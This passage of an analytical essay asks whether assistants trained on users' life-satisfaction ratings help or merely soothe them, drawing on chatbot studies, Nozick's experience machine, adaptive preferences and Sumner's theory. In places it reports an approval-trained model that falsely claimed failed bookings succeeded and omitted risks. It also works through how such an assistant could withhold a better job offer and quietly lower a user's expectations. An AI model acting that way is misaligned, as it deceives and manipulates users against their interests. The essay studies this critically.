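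The main outcomes were closeness, reliance, disclosure, comfort with asking for advice and regret, so the study doesn't show whether anyone's wellbeing changed. It also had no group that stayed away from chatbots, so the fall in comfort with asking humans could have another cause, such as five days of thinking about difficult relationships. The change would matter for someone like Maya if she stopped asking coworkers, who may know of vacancies, but Akbulut and colleagues measured how comfortable people said they felt asking for advice, not whether they asked.

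In one small example from the study, participants' reports did not match their behaviour. Those whose model had memory said they disclosed no more about themselves than those whose model had none. But when the researchers counted personal disclosures in the messages, the number grew faster in the group with memory.

### People who use chatbots for company

Trials last weeks, but some people use companion chatbots for years. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) reports a survey of 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, including friends, partners and therapists. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". The researchers measured wellbeing with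 six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing, and the difference was larger for those who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a great deal. The link also appeared when the researchers identified companionship use from chat histories donated by 237 users, so it is less likely to come only from how gloomy people describe their habits. Across all users, though, those who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing. People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but doing so didn't make up for the lower wellbeing that went with having so few.

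All of this comes from one survey, so the direction of causation is unclear. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may seek out a chatbot because they are lonely.

To learn more about the order of events, the same group surveyed users again after about a year (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*), and 439 of the original 1,182 participants took part. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still be doing so, and to use them more for company and confide in them more. Heavier use at the start did not by itself predict lower wellbeing later, but heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower wellbeing, mostly because these users also reported spending less time with other people in person.

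The effect by this route is small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive reported 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and time with people predicted wellbeing at a rate of about 0.14, so the combined effect is 0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so people may have felt worse first, then withdrawn from others and turned to the chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had dropped out before that survey.

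*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so may have made them lonelier. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the journal article on the experiments by De Freitas's group, reports that companion apps do relieve loneliness, although De Freitas has said that the relief was gone by the next day. The two findings are compatible if brief relief makes it a little easier to put off seeing people.

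### What the researchers recorded without asking

The studies described here include some evidence that doesn't depend on what users said about themselves, but nearly all of it concerns the chatbot.

| Study | How researchers measured wellbeing | What they recorded without asking the user |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Symptom questionnaires | Messages sent and hours of use |
| Advice from GPT-4o | Ten questionnaires, combined | Transcripts of the conversations |
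| Relationship-seeking models | Four questionnaires, combined | Whether people chose to say goodbye |
| Personalised advice | Not among the main outcomes | Disclosures in people's messages |
| Character.AI, one survey | Six questions | Chat histories from 237 users |
| Character.AI, one year later | A questionnaire on thriving | Nothing in the main results |

Users' reports of their own behaviour, such as how they slept, how much they saw friends and relatives, and whether they followed advice, are the closest these results come to a functional outcome. None of the results comes from the WSAS, or from an employer, a school, a clinic or anyone else who knows the user. The two UK trials combined answers about sleep and social contact with answers about mood and loneliness, so the scores might not have shown it if people's behaviour got worse while their feelings improved, or the reverse. Only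 the one-year study of Character.AI users reported time with other people separately. The result was unfavourable but small, and its cause was uncertain.

The trials therefore rarely test whether people who feel better also function better. Their null results are some evidence against the claim that ordinary chatbots make people lastingly happier, because a soothing effect strong enough to mislead a developer for weeks should have appeared in those scores. They are weaker evidence about lowered standards, because neither UK trial used a model trained to raise wellbeing scores.

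In the GPT-4o trial, 64.8% of the people whose conversations were about their careers later said they had followed the advice. The researchers asked how these people felt, but did not report whether any of them had applied for a job, worked fewer hours or earned more.

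## If someone feels content, what could be missing from their life?

Suppose researchers had tracked Maya's job and debts as closely as her moods, and found that a month of consolation made her feel better but changed nothing else. Whether her life is going better depends on what makes a life good for the person living it. Philosophers have long disagreed about this, and since the 1970s much of their argument has been about Nozick's experience machine.

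### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) supposes that neuropsychologists can give a person any experience they would like by stimulating their brain. Customers float in a tank with electrodes attached, unaware that they are there and believing that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they come out briefly to choose their next two years of experiences from a large library. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside for other people's sake.

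Nozick expects people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has spent years in a tank is "an indeterminate blob", neither courageous nor kind nor witty. The machine also limits them to a world that other people have made, with no contact with any deeper reality. He then imagines one machine that would turn people into whatever sort of person they wished to be, and another that would bring about in the world any result they would have produced. These still disturb him, because the machines would live people's lives for them.

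His target is the view that only experiences matter to how well a person's life goes. The argument can be written in three steps:

1. If only experiences matter, then no life is better for a person than a life of the best possible experiences on the machine.
2. Some lives are better for a person than that one.
3. Therefore, something other than experiences matters.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps, and the dispute is mostly about step 2. Nozick supports it by expecting people to refuse the machine. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi objects that something isn't valuable merely because most people value it. Most people value wealth, for example, but someone who doesn't isn't wrong. He thinks the argument is more convincing as an inference to the best explanation, where so many people care about reality for its own sake because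 it is worth caring about. Anyone with a better explanation of the refusal can then resist the conclusion. Readers have found so many different arguments in Nozick's few paragraphs that Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, wonders whether the passage is a kind of Rorschach test.

### The deceived businessman

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick writes that few parents would want their child to have a life of great satisfactions that all depended on deceptions. The child might be proud of artworks that critics only pretend to admire, and devoted to a partner who is secretly unfaithful. Buscicchi describes a similar case that Shelly Kagan published in 1994. One businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. Another has the same experiences, but everyone around him is deceiving him for personal gain. If only experiences matter,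 the two lives are equally good for the men who live them, which seems wrong to most readers.

According to Nozick, the deceived man is pleased about being loved by his family, not just about thinking he is. Unlike someone in the experience machine, he runs a real business, makes his own decisions and has a character. But he lacks his family's love and respect, and he is wrong to believe he has them.

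Some assistants could put people in his position. The model that Williams and colleagues trained for approval told simulated users that their bookings had succeeded when they had failed. A real customer who believed it would be happy about a holiday that had not been booked. But Maya knows that she works unpaid overtime and owes money. The comparison would fit her only if the assistant had consoled her with something untrue, for instance that everyone in her line of work does as much overtime without pay.

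### What three theories of wellbeing imply about Maya

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. Desire theorists think that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists think that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists vary, but often include knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure. The table applies these theories to Maya, who is still in the same job after a month of soothing.

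| Theory | What she has gained | What she may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Every pleasant hour, and every hour of worry she was spared | Nothing, unless another job would have made her happier |
| Desire satisfaction | Relief, if she wanted to feel better | The better hours and smaller debt that she still wants |
| Objective list | Pleasure | Other goods that her job keeps from her, such as time with friends or work she is proud of |

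All three count her relief as a gain, so none of them implies that consoling her was worthless.

A hedonist can still criticise the assistant if soothing costs Maya more happiness later. Suppose she can have either soothing or help with a job search, and treat the earlier figures as points of pleasantness per month. The search makes three months worse by 1 point each, and has a 30% chance of leading to a job that makes the next 24 months better by 3 points each. On average it is worth

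0.3 × 3 × 24 − 3 × 1 = 18.6 points.

Soothing adds 1.2 points for every month it works. If it wears off after three months, it adds only 3.6 points, and a hedonist should recommend the job search. If it works for more than 15.5 months, a hedonist should recommend soothing, even though Maya never gets away from the overtime. So hedonists have a strong objection only to comfort that soon fades.

On the usual version of the desire theory, Maya has to actually get the better hours. Buscicchi also describes a version on which believing you are getting what you want is enough. Even that version would offer little defense of the assistant, because Maya knows she still has the old job.

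Philosophers generally thought that the experience machine posed no problem for desire theories, since most people want a real life and wouldn't get one in the tank. Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) questions this. Buscicchi describes one difficulty, which is that some people do want to plug in, and the theory seems to imply that they should. Maya's case raises a related problem if the assistant talks her out of wanting another job, because she then no longer has the desire that counted against soothing her.

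Nozick avoided this problem in 1989 by arguing that a connection to reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that people desire it because it matters. This is close to an objective list theory of well-being that includes connection to reality. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and a developer who did so would be deciding for Maya what is good for her.

### Do people really refuse the machine?

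Nozick posed his scenario only to his readers. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the original version to 79 first-year students in New Zealand, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality.

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina, had already asked whether such answers show a love of reality or only a reluctance to change. He reversed the story. A stranger comes to the door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. Each version went to about 24 students and described their real life differently. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported these results:

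| What the students learned about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

In another version, students learned only that their real life was not at all like the one they knew, and 59% stayed in the machine.

De Brigard attributed the pattern to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates how strong this bias can be with an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. They could easily swap, but only about 10% did. Roughly half should have swapped if they had simply chosen the one they liked better. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) suggests that people may also refuse the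 machine because they dislike risk.

The reversed case doesn't show that reality counts for nothing. About half the students who knew nothing about their real life were willing to give up everything familiar to return to it. The 13% figure, which Buscicchi gives without mentioning the prison, reflects attitudes to prison as much as attitudes to reality. With 24 people in a group, a result of 50% is compatible with anything from about 30% to 70% in a larger population. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversed case is still affected by a bias toward staying put, which now favors staying in the machine.

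Weijers therefore designed a case in which neither option is the status quo. A stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Asked what would be best for Boris himself, 55% of 82 students picked the machine, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's machine. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a set of slides, breaks down this gap of about 40 points. Removing the status quo accounts for 12 points, choosing for a stranger for another 12, and clearing up distractions in the story for 16.

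Some of those distractions are doubts about the machine. Of the students who refused Nozick's offer, 34% gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, such as worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to their families, although Nozick had ruled that out. According to Buscicchi, Guido Löhr's 2018 study found such lapses in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the other people who did. Not every such answer is a mistake, though. Weijers counted students who found the machine unnatural as overreacting, but Buscicchi replies that its artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

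In his 2018 slides, Weijers also describes a test of how much relationships affect people's answers. He told 140 Americans, recruited online, that they could enter a machine permanently and meet improved versions of their favourite people there. Asked what would be best for themselves, ignoring everyone else, 42% said they should accept. He then told another 101 people that their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept. Weijers infers that reality is worth much less to people without their families. That seems right, but it doesn't help the hedonist much. In both cases the machine would have supplied more enjoyable copies of those relatives, so people who refused for the sake of the real ones cared about more than how enjoyable the company was. Some may also have been reluctant to desert their families, despite the instruction to ignore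 them.

Together, these studies have changed how specialists use the case. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) argue that it no longer supports Nozick's inference, because people don't overwhelmingly prefer reality in cleaner versions of the story, and small changes that shouldn't matter shift their answers a great deal.

### Explaining the intuition away

Hedonists such as Roger Crisp reply that even a widespread aversion to the experience machine may come from something other than the value of reality. Matthew Silverstein, in one of several proposals Buscicchi reviews, argues that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, so even the wish to stay in reality comes from it. His argument assumes that people are ultimately moved only by pleasure, and people who turn down a lifetime of it look like counterexamples. A weaker version is more plausible. Imagining the moment of plugging in is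 unpleasant, and people may refuse partly to avoid that feeling, although Nozick tells them to disregard it.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer a different explanation. Unlike a novelist in a tank, a novelist in the real world gives other people something to read. People may therefore be judging that the real life is morally better and mistaking this for a judgement that it is better for the novelist. Disgust at the people deceiving the businessman could similarly affect judgements about how his life is going, since it is hard to set aside.

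A hedonist can also argue that people would learn to value the truth even if only pleasure mattered, because caring about the truth usually makes them happier. For example, a man who checks whether his partners are honest will generally end up happier than one who doesn't. But this explains why people believe that truth matters in itself without showing that the belief is false. The value people place on pleasure has a similar explanation, since creatures that enjoyed eating were more likely to survive, and hedonists don't conclude that pleasure is worthless.

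Lin (2016), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, defends a narrower use of the thought experiment. It compares two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one lived in reality and one in a machine, without asking which anyone would choose. If hedonism is true, the two lives are equally good for the people who live them. The real one seems better, which is some reason to think hedonism false, though Lin doesn't claim that this refutes it. Reluctance to change can't affect the comparison, because both lives are complete and neither belongs to the reader.

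Rowland tried a similar comparison on 81 people recruited online. He rewrote the story of Boris so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality, and 73 people (90%) said Boris should choose reality. Buscicchi objects that participants had no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist thinks. Rowland had anticipated this by asking them to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and most said that reality mattered in itself.

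Buscicchi's other objection, the *freebie problem*, is harder to answer. Someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still pick the real life, because it is just as pleasant and there is a 5% chance that reality is worth having. So when 90% of people pick reality, that shows they give it some weight, but not how much.

How much each one counts matters in Maya's case, because she may have to choose between comfort and a better job. Rowland thinks many people believe that living in reality is good for us but that pleasure usually matters more. This would explain why De Brigard's students were far more willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. It would also explain why opinion on Boris was split when the machine was much more pleasant, and nearly unanimous when it wasn't. If Rowland is right, the experiments give developers a reason to treat contentment as part of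 wellbeing, but not all of it.

### How closely an assistant resembles the machine

Someone in Nozick's tank would put themselves on the top step of the Cantril ladder, and a developer who used the ladder as a reward would count this as complete success. A soothing assistant could score well in the same way. Nozick's first two reasons for refusing the tank, that we want to actually do things and to be a certain kind of person, also apply in part. Praise could leave Maya feeling ready for an interview she has not rehearsed, and more capable than she has become.

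But the machine replaces a whole life, while Maya talks to her assistant for an hour in the evening and still goes to work. Nozick did not object to short spells on the machine. He thought they might give acceptable pleasure "in limited doses" or even change people in ways that helped them afterwards, as therapy can. An hour of comfort after a bad day is a small dose. His objection would apply to Maya only if the comfort replaced what she could have done about her job.

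The machine also fills people's minds with events that aren't happening, whereas Maya knows about her overtime and debts, which are real, and the conversation changes how she feels about them. A closer parallel is the "experience pill" that Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared with the machine. As Buscicchi describes it, the pill greatly improves how people feel but leaves their perception of the world intact. Only 29% of participants were willing to use the machine, but 53% were willing to take the pill. Buscicchi thinks the two results answer different questions, because the pill raises the issue of whether feelings suit the situation, not whether the situation is real. Likewise, Maya's relief isn't an illusion, but it may not suit a job that is still exploiting her. About half of the participants would apparently accept that kind of relief for themselves, so a person can reject the machine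 and still see little wrong with the assistant.

It is reasonable to worry that an assistant will stop providing comfort, whereas Nozick's thought experiment assumes that his machine won't break down. Replika's users lost the companion they knew overnight. Someone who had put off looking for a new job while an assistant made them feel better would still be in the old job after losing that comfort.

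Finally, people enter the machine by choice, and Nozick's first customers come out every two years to reconsider, whereas Maya never chose to mind her job less and may not notice the change. The company may have wronged her, but on a hedonist view her lack of choice makes no difference to how well her life is going. The philosopher L. W. Sumner would disagree, because on his theory satisfaction counts towards wellbeing only if it is informed and the person's own.

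## Does contentment count for less when a person has lowered their expectations?

Suppose Maya rates her life 5.2 instead of 4 only because she has come to want less from work. Nozick's objection has little force here, because nobody has deceived her about her job. But philosophers and economists have another reason to doubt this kind of contentment, which they usually explain with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

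### The fox and the grapes

A hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes, so he decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable to argue against the form of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he only thinks so because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls a preference that has adjusted to the available options in this way an *adaptive preference*.

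In a preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton points out that the fable is slightly misleading. The fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour, but he could have stopped wanting them without believing anything false. Maya is like a fox who did that, so her contentment can be suspect even if everything her assistant told her was true.

Holton describes two problems that Elster finds with taking such satisfaction at face value. First, if people's wants adapted completely, any outcome would satisfy them, so their satisfaction couldn't show which outcome to choose. A developer would face the same problem if Maya's standards fell so far that she gave her present job and a better one the same rating. Second, the fox would still have been better off with the grapes. That is an appeal to intuition, and a hedonist would agree only if the grapes would have given the fox more pleasure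 than he gets without them.

Elster doesn't object to every adjustment. A Stoic or Buddhist may deliberately try to want only what the world offers, which Elster calls *character planning*. The fox's wants changed "behind his back". Elster observes that unnoticed adjustment tends to go too far and to work by belittling what is out of reach, while a planner can trim their wants to fit what is possible. Maya would be planning if she decided that work would stay dull for now and that she would put her energy into a choir. If she found herself saying that people who change jobs always regret it, she would be closer to the fox, and might turn down a good offer.

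It is hard to say exactly what the difference is. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that it can't just be that the fox adjusts unconsciously, because people form most preferences unconsciously, including the desire for food. He objects instead to *covert influence*, where whatever explains a preference would stop explaining it if the person knew about it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People in the audience want ice cream and think this is because ice cream is nice. Anyone who learned about the advertisements would have to find another reason for the desire or disown it.

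Maya's new standards would be covertly influenced in this sense if she thought she had reached a wiser view of work but actually held it because the assistant had been trained to say whatever raised her rating. Colburn allows that someone may knowingly put themselves in the hands of an expert in covert persuasion, since the decision is open even if the technique isn't. That would apply if Maya asked the assistant for this kind of help.

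### When adapting is reasonable

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument doesn't establish that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. More generally, Bruckner holds that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. A runner with damaged knees who takes up swimming and comes to prefer it has adapted to a restriction, and has no reason to regret the new preference. Most adults have given up some ambition in this way, and would be worse off if they still longed for it.

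This defence of consoling Maya is weaker if she could get another job, because the case for adapting depends on the better option being closed. An assistant that lowers her standards may also change what she would endorse. Colburn describes an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she had no such disobedient desires. On reflection she would side with obedience, because her upbringing shaped the values she uses to judge her desires. If Maya had come to believe, over months of conversation with the assistant, that wanting more is ungrateful, she might endorse her lower standards just as sincerely.

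*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that only some adaptive preferences are irrational. In those cases, people keep giving the same reason but change what they mean by it. Maya might say, as she always has, that she wants a job that respects her time. A year ago she meant leaving at six, and now she means having a manager who apologises for calling on Sundays. A satisfaction survey would miss the change, because she could honestly agree both times that she wanted her time respected.

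### Small mercies

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about measuring poverty. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, quotes his 1985 remark that a person who is ill-fed, unsheltered and ill can still score high on happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen therefore rejects happiness as the measure of wellbeing. The *capability approach*, which he developed with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, instead assesses wellbeing by what people are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum regards preferences as adaptive when injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has led people not to want the things on her list of central capabilities.

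A second objection to soothing Maya is that her rise from 4 to 5.2 reflects what she has learned to expect, so it is poor evidence that her life has improved. This objection applies even if the assistant doesn't deceive her or simulate anything. Sen worried that people adjust to hardship over time, and that anyone who relies on their satisfaction will then overlook the hardship. An assistant can also be rewarded for that adjustment.

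The evidence on how often people adapt to hardship is mixed. Tania Burchardt analysed a long-running study of British people born in 1970 and found that deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds stayed in full-time education when they had the option. This shows that hardship shapes aspirations, but not that it makes people content. David Clark, writing about development studies, concluded that the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support. Maya's original score of 4 fits his conclusion, since she had not become content with the overtime and debt on her own. If people always adapted to bad jobs without help, an assistant could do little to make them more content by lowering their standards.

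Serene Khader, a philosopher who has studied groups of women with adaptive preferences, accepts that such preferences exist but warns that outsiders often misapply the label. They may blame a person's psychology when the person has no better option. They may overlook a trade-off, for example if Maya stayed in her job because it was close to her mother's home. Or they may fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. A similar dispute concerns women who stay with violent partners. According to *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of public opinion on such a case, some theories treat these women as irrational or lacking autonomy, while others hold that accepting abuse can be reasonable given the alternatives.

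Khader's definition is narrow. A preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and unlikely to have formed under better ones. Maya's acceptance of her job might not qualify, because unpaid overtime and a debt don't clearly deprive her of basic flourishing. Khader is right that this gives a developer little right to tell Maya that she isn't really content. But the developer can accept the criticism of the assistant without overruling her, by not treating her contentment as proof that the job is fine and not rewarding the assistant for producing it.

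Khader recommends that practitioners who suspect adaptation discuss it with the people concerned and look for a way forward with them. An assistant could do this with Maya by reminding her that she once wanted to leave and asking what has changed. But if her rating determined the assistant's reward, one of her answers would earn it more than the other.

### What disabled people report

The strongest case against discounting people's contentment comes from research on disabled people. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people and found that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outsiders would think their daily lives undesirable. In one earlier study listed by the Independent Living Institute, three-quarters of people with spinal cord injuries rated their quality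 of life good or excellent, and the amount of paralysis made no difference. In another, fewer than a third of people with quadriplegia who used ventilators were dissatisfied with their lives. Hospital staff consistently overestimated how depressed their patients with spinal injuries were.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing such reports as adaptive preferences. Anyone who does so must assume that disability makes a life worse, and the reports are some of the best evidence about whether it does. The hospital staff's error shows that outsiders' guesses can be less reliable than the reports.

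Albrecht and Devlieger's 54.3%, however, comes from semi-structured interviews, which are better suited to explaining people's answers than to estimating how common they are, and nearly half of the group did not rate their lives that highly. Results also differ by type of disability. *Self-rated health and quality of life in adults attending regional disability services* reports interviews with 427 people at centres in Ireland. The 247 with intellectual disabilities rated their quality of life higher than the general population did, while the 180 with physical or sensory disabilities rated theirs lower. All used disability services, so they may not represent disabled people who don't.

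The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014) quotes the sociologist Tom Shakespeare, who distinguishes three ways that high ratings can also come about. In *adaptation*, people find another way to do something, such as wheeling to a place instead of walking. In *coping*, they redefine what they expect, so that half a mile satisfies someone who used to want a ten-mile ramble. In *accommodation*, they learn to value other things. In the terms used for Maya's rating, adaptation improves a person's life conditions and coping lowers their standards. Accommodation changes what the standards are about, so it is harder to call a rise or a fall. Shakespeare's "adaptation" is almost the opposite of Elster's. Albrecht and Devlieger found that good quality of life depended on a balance of body, mind and spirit and on harmonious relationships. Relationships are life conditions, so some of the contentment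 they recorded probably reflects lives that are going well.

The same evidence weakens the argument that Maya's lower standards must be worse because her earlier self would have rejected them. Many people would expect paralysis to ruin their lives, but many who become paralysed find that it doesn't. Their later judgement deserves more trust because they have learned what the life is like. Maya, however, had already been doing her job for a long time when she rated her life 4. Her later rating of 5.2 might be better informed if a month of consolation helped her notice that she enjoyed her colleagues, but not if it taught her nothing new about the job or herself. Which rating should decide the assistant's reward is a separate question about how to write the training objective.

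### Learning what colleagues earn

If lower expectations can raise satisfaction without improving a life, information about better options may lower satisfaction while helping the person. *Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2012) tested part of this idea after the *Sacramento Bee* put the salaries of California's public employees on a searchable website in 2008. The researchers emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses to tell them about the site, then surveyed all the staff a few days later.

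The economists describe a worker's satisfaction, apart from individual differences in taste, as

u(w) + v(w − m),

where w is her own pay and m is what she believes her colleagues earn. The first part is what her pay is worth to her, and the second is how she feels about the comparison. A worker who knows nothing about other salaries is assumed to think that she earns about the same as everyone else, so w − m is 0 and the second part is also 0. If she then finds out that her colleagues earn more, w − m becomes negative and her satisfaction falls, although her pay hasn't changed. Consolation does the reverse, by making the same job compare better.

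The email raised the share of people who used the site from 19% to nearly 50%, and at the one campus that was asked, most of the new users looked up people in their own department. Among the 6,411 people whose answers could be matched to salary records, it had these effects:

| Outcome | Paid below the median for their unit | Paid above it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with job and pay | Down by a tenth of a standard deviation | No clear change |
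| "Very likely" to look for a new job | Up by 4.3 percentage points | No clear change |
| Dissatisfied and very likely to look | Up by 5.2 percentage points | No clear change |

The effects were concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter of each unit. They are averages over everyone who received the email, including those who never visited the site, so the effect on people who looked because of the email was probably larger. At one campus, Card and colleagues sent other staff a similar email about a site that listed only top administrators' salaries. That email had no such effect on low-paid workers, so the change didn't come just from raising the subject of pay inequality.

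Only about a fifth of staff answered the survey. It is also less certain that the information improved anyone's life. Two to three years later, people in the lowest-paid quarter who had received the email were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have left, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure of. The researchers also did not find that underpaid staff who had received it got larger raises. California was in a deep recession, which may have kept dissatisfied people in their jobs.

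Still, underpaid staff could use the information to ask for a raise or look for another job. Card and colleagues had considered a model in which workers don't mind earning less than others and treat colleagues' high pay as a sign of what they could earn themselves, so learning about it makes them more satisfied. The survey showed the opposite, but Card and colleagues acknowledge that the information might improve low-paid workers' prospects while lowering the satisfaction they report. A developer who used the satisfaction index as a reward would count telling these workers what their colleagues earned as harm.

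### What an assistant gains by saying nothing

Suppose Maya's assistant knows that a competitor pays more for the same work and doesn't expect overtime. If it tells her, her present job looks worse and her rating drops from 4 to 3.4. She also has a 10% chance of moving to the competitor within a month, and a 30% chance within a year, and would then rate her life 7. After a month, her average rating would be

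0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.76,

which is lower than if the assistant had said nothing. The table compares this with silence, and with soothing that lowers her standards.

| What the assistant does | Average rating after a month | Average rating after a year | Her life after a year, by her original standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the competitor | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Says nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
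| Says nothing and lowers her standards | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4 |

Telling her about the competitor earns the assistant a higher reward than saying nothing only if the chance that she moves before the survey is above one in six. If the developer waited a year to survey her, telling her would therefore earn more than saying nothing. But the assistant would earn still more by keeping quiet about the competitor and teaching her to expect less. This assumes that her disappointment lasts all year. If it faded, telling her would earn somewhat more.

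In the salary experiment, information about pay lowered the satisfaction of people below the median and made no clear difference to the rest. This suggests that an assistant that knew roughly what its users earned could learn to avoid discussing pay with the underpaid, who have the most to gain from the information. Card and colleagues note that employers have a similar incentive to keep salaries secret, because disclosure lowers satisfaction among low-paid staff more than it raises it among high-paid staff. About a third of US companies had contracts that forbade employees to discuss their pay.

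Some evidence suggests that training on approval can teach a model to leave things out. The model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to omit the drawbacks of risky choices. Omissions are also hard to catch. If the assistant gave Maya a kind and accurate answer about coping with stress, a filter or reviewer would have to know about the competitor to notice that anything was missing.

Silence is sometimes the right choice. If Maya couldn't move because she was caring for her mother, unprompted news of a better job far away might only upset her. People with no prospect of leaving may reasonably prefer not to know what they are missing, and a thoughtful friend would respect that. But training an assistant on Maya's rating would encourage it to keep quiet even if she could use the information, as long as she couldn't do so before the survey.

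If a worker asked what competitors paid, an evasive answer would probably annoy her and lower the assistant's reward. But someone who has stopped expecting better hours has less reason to ask.

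## Can an authenticity test pick out manipulated contentment?

Maya's contentment may depend on her not knowing certain facts, such as the competitor's better hours, or on standards she picked up from the assistant without noticing. L. W. Sumner's theory of wellbeing discounts both kinds of satisfaction but still leaves people as the judges of their own lives. A developer could turn this theory into a test.

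### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, rejects hedonism and desire theories and connects wellbeing closely with life satisfaction. But he counts a person's satisfaction as wellbeing only if it is *authentic*, meaning informed and autonomous. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, a critical article on the theory, states the conditions roughly as follows:

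- **Information:** the person's satisfaction does not rest on false beliefs about parts of their life that clearly matter to them.
- **Autonomy:** their satisfaction does not result from something like coercion, indoctrination or exploitation.

People meet the information condition when nothing further they could learn would change how they evaluate their lives. If Maya's office used to be a brewery, she can be well informed without knowing it. If hearing about the competitor would lower her rating, her present rating is uninformed, even though nobody has lied to her. The underpaid university staff became less content when they could look up their colleagues' salaries, so their earlier satisfaction was uninformed too.

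Sumner rejected a version of this condition that depended on whether people's beliefs were justified. *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* (2010) quotes his reason: it would dictate how much being poorly informed should matter to people, and "that is for them to decide". He treats the deceived businessman, whose family only pretends to love him, in the same way. Once the man learns the truth, he may say that his life was a farce or that it was great anyway, and Sumner accepts either answer as settling how well his life went during the deception.

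The autonomy condition is meant for people such as a beggar without hope or a dominated housewife, who may say they are satisfied because their standards have been "artificially lowered or distorted". Sumner's objection is that they never had the chance to form their own values, not that their values are mistaken. Petersen points out that Sumner does not develop a full account of autonomy, and this matters for Maya. A month of sympathetic conversation is plainly not coercion, but a developer would want to know whether it counts as a mild form of indoctrination.

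### Telling the user and asking again

One way to apply both conditions is to ask whether a person's satisfaction would survive learning the relevant facts, including how they came to see their life as they do. A developer could try this directly:

1. Before the user starts, record how they rate their life and what they want from it, in their own words.
2. After a month with the assistant, ask for the rating again.
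3. Have someone other than the assistant explain how it influenced the user's outlook and which options it left out.
4. Wait a couple of weeks, so that the answer doesn't depend on the user's first reaction.
5. Ask for the rating once more, and ask whether the user is glad that their outlook changed in this way.
6. Count only the satisfaction that survives.

Maya might learn that the company rewarded the assistant whenever her rating rose, that in 22 of their 30 conversations the assistant suggested caring less about work, and that it never mentioned a competitor that pays more and expects no overtime. She might be angry and start applying for jobs. Or she might say that the advice was good, whatever the reason for it.

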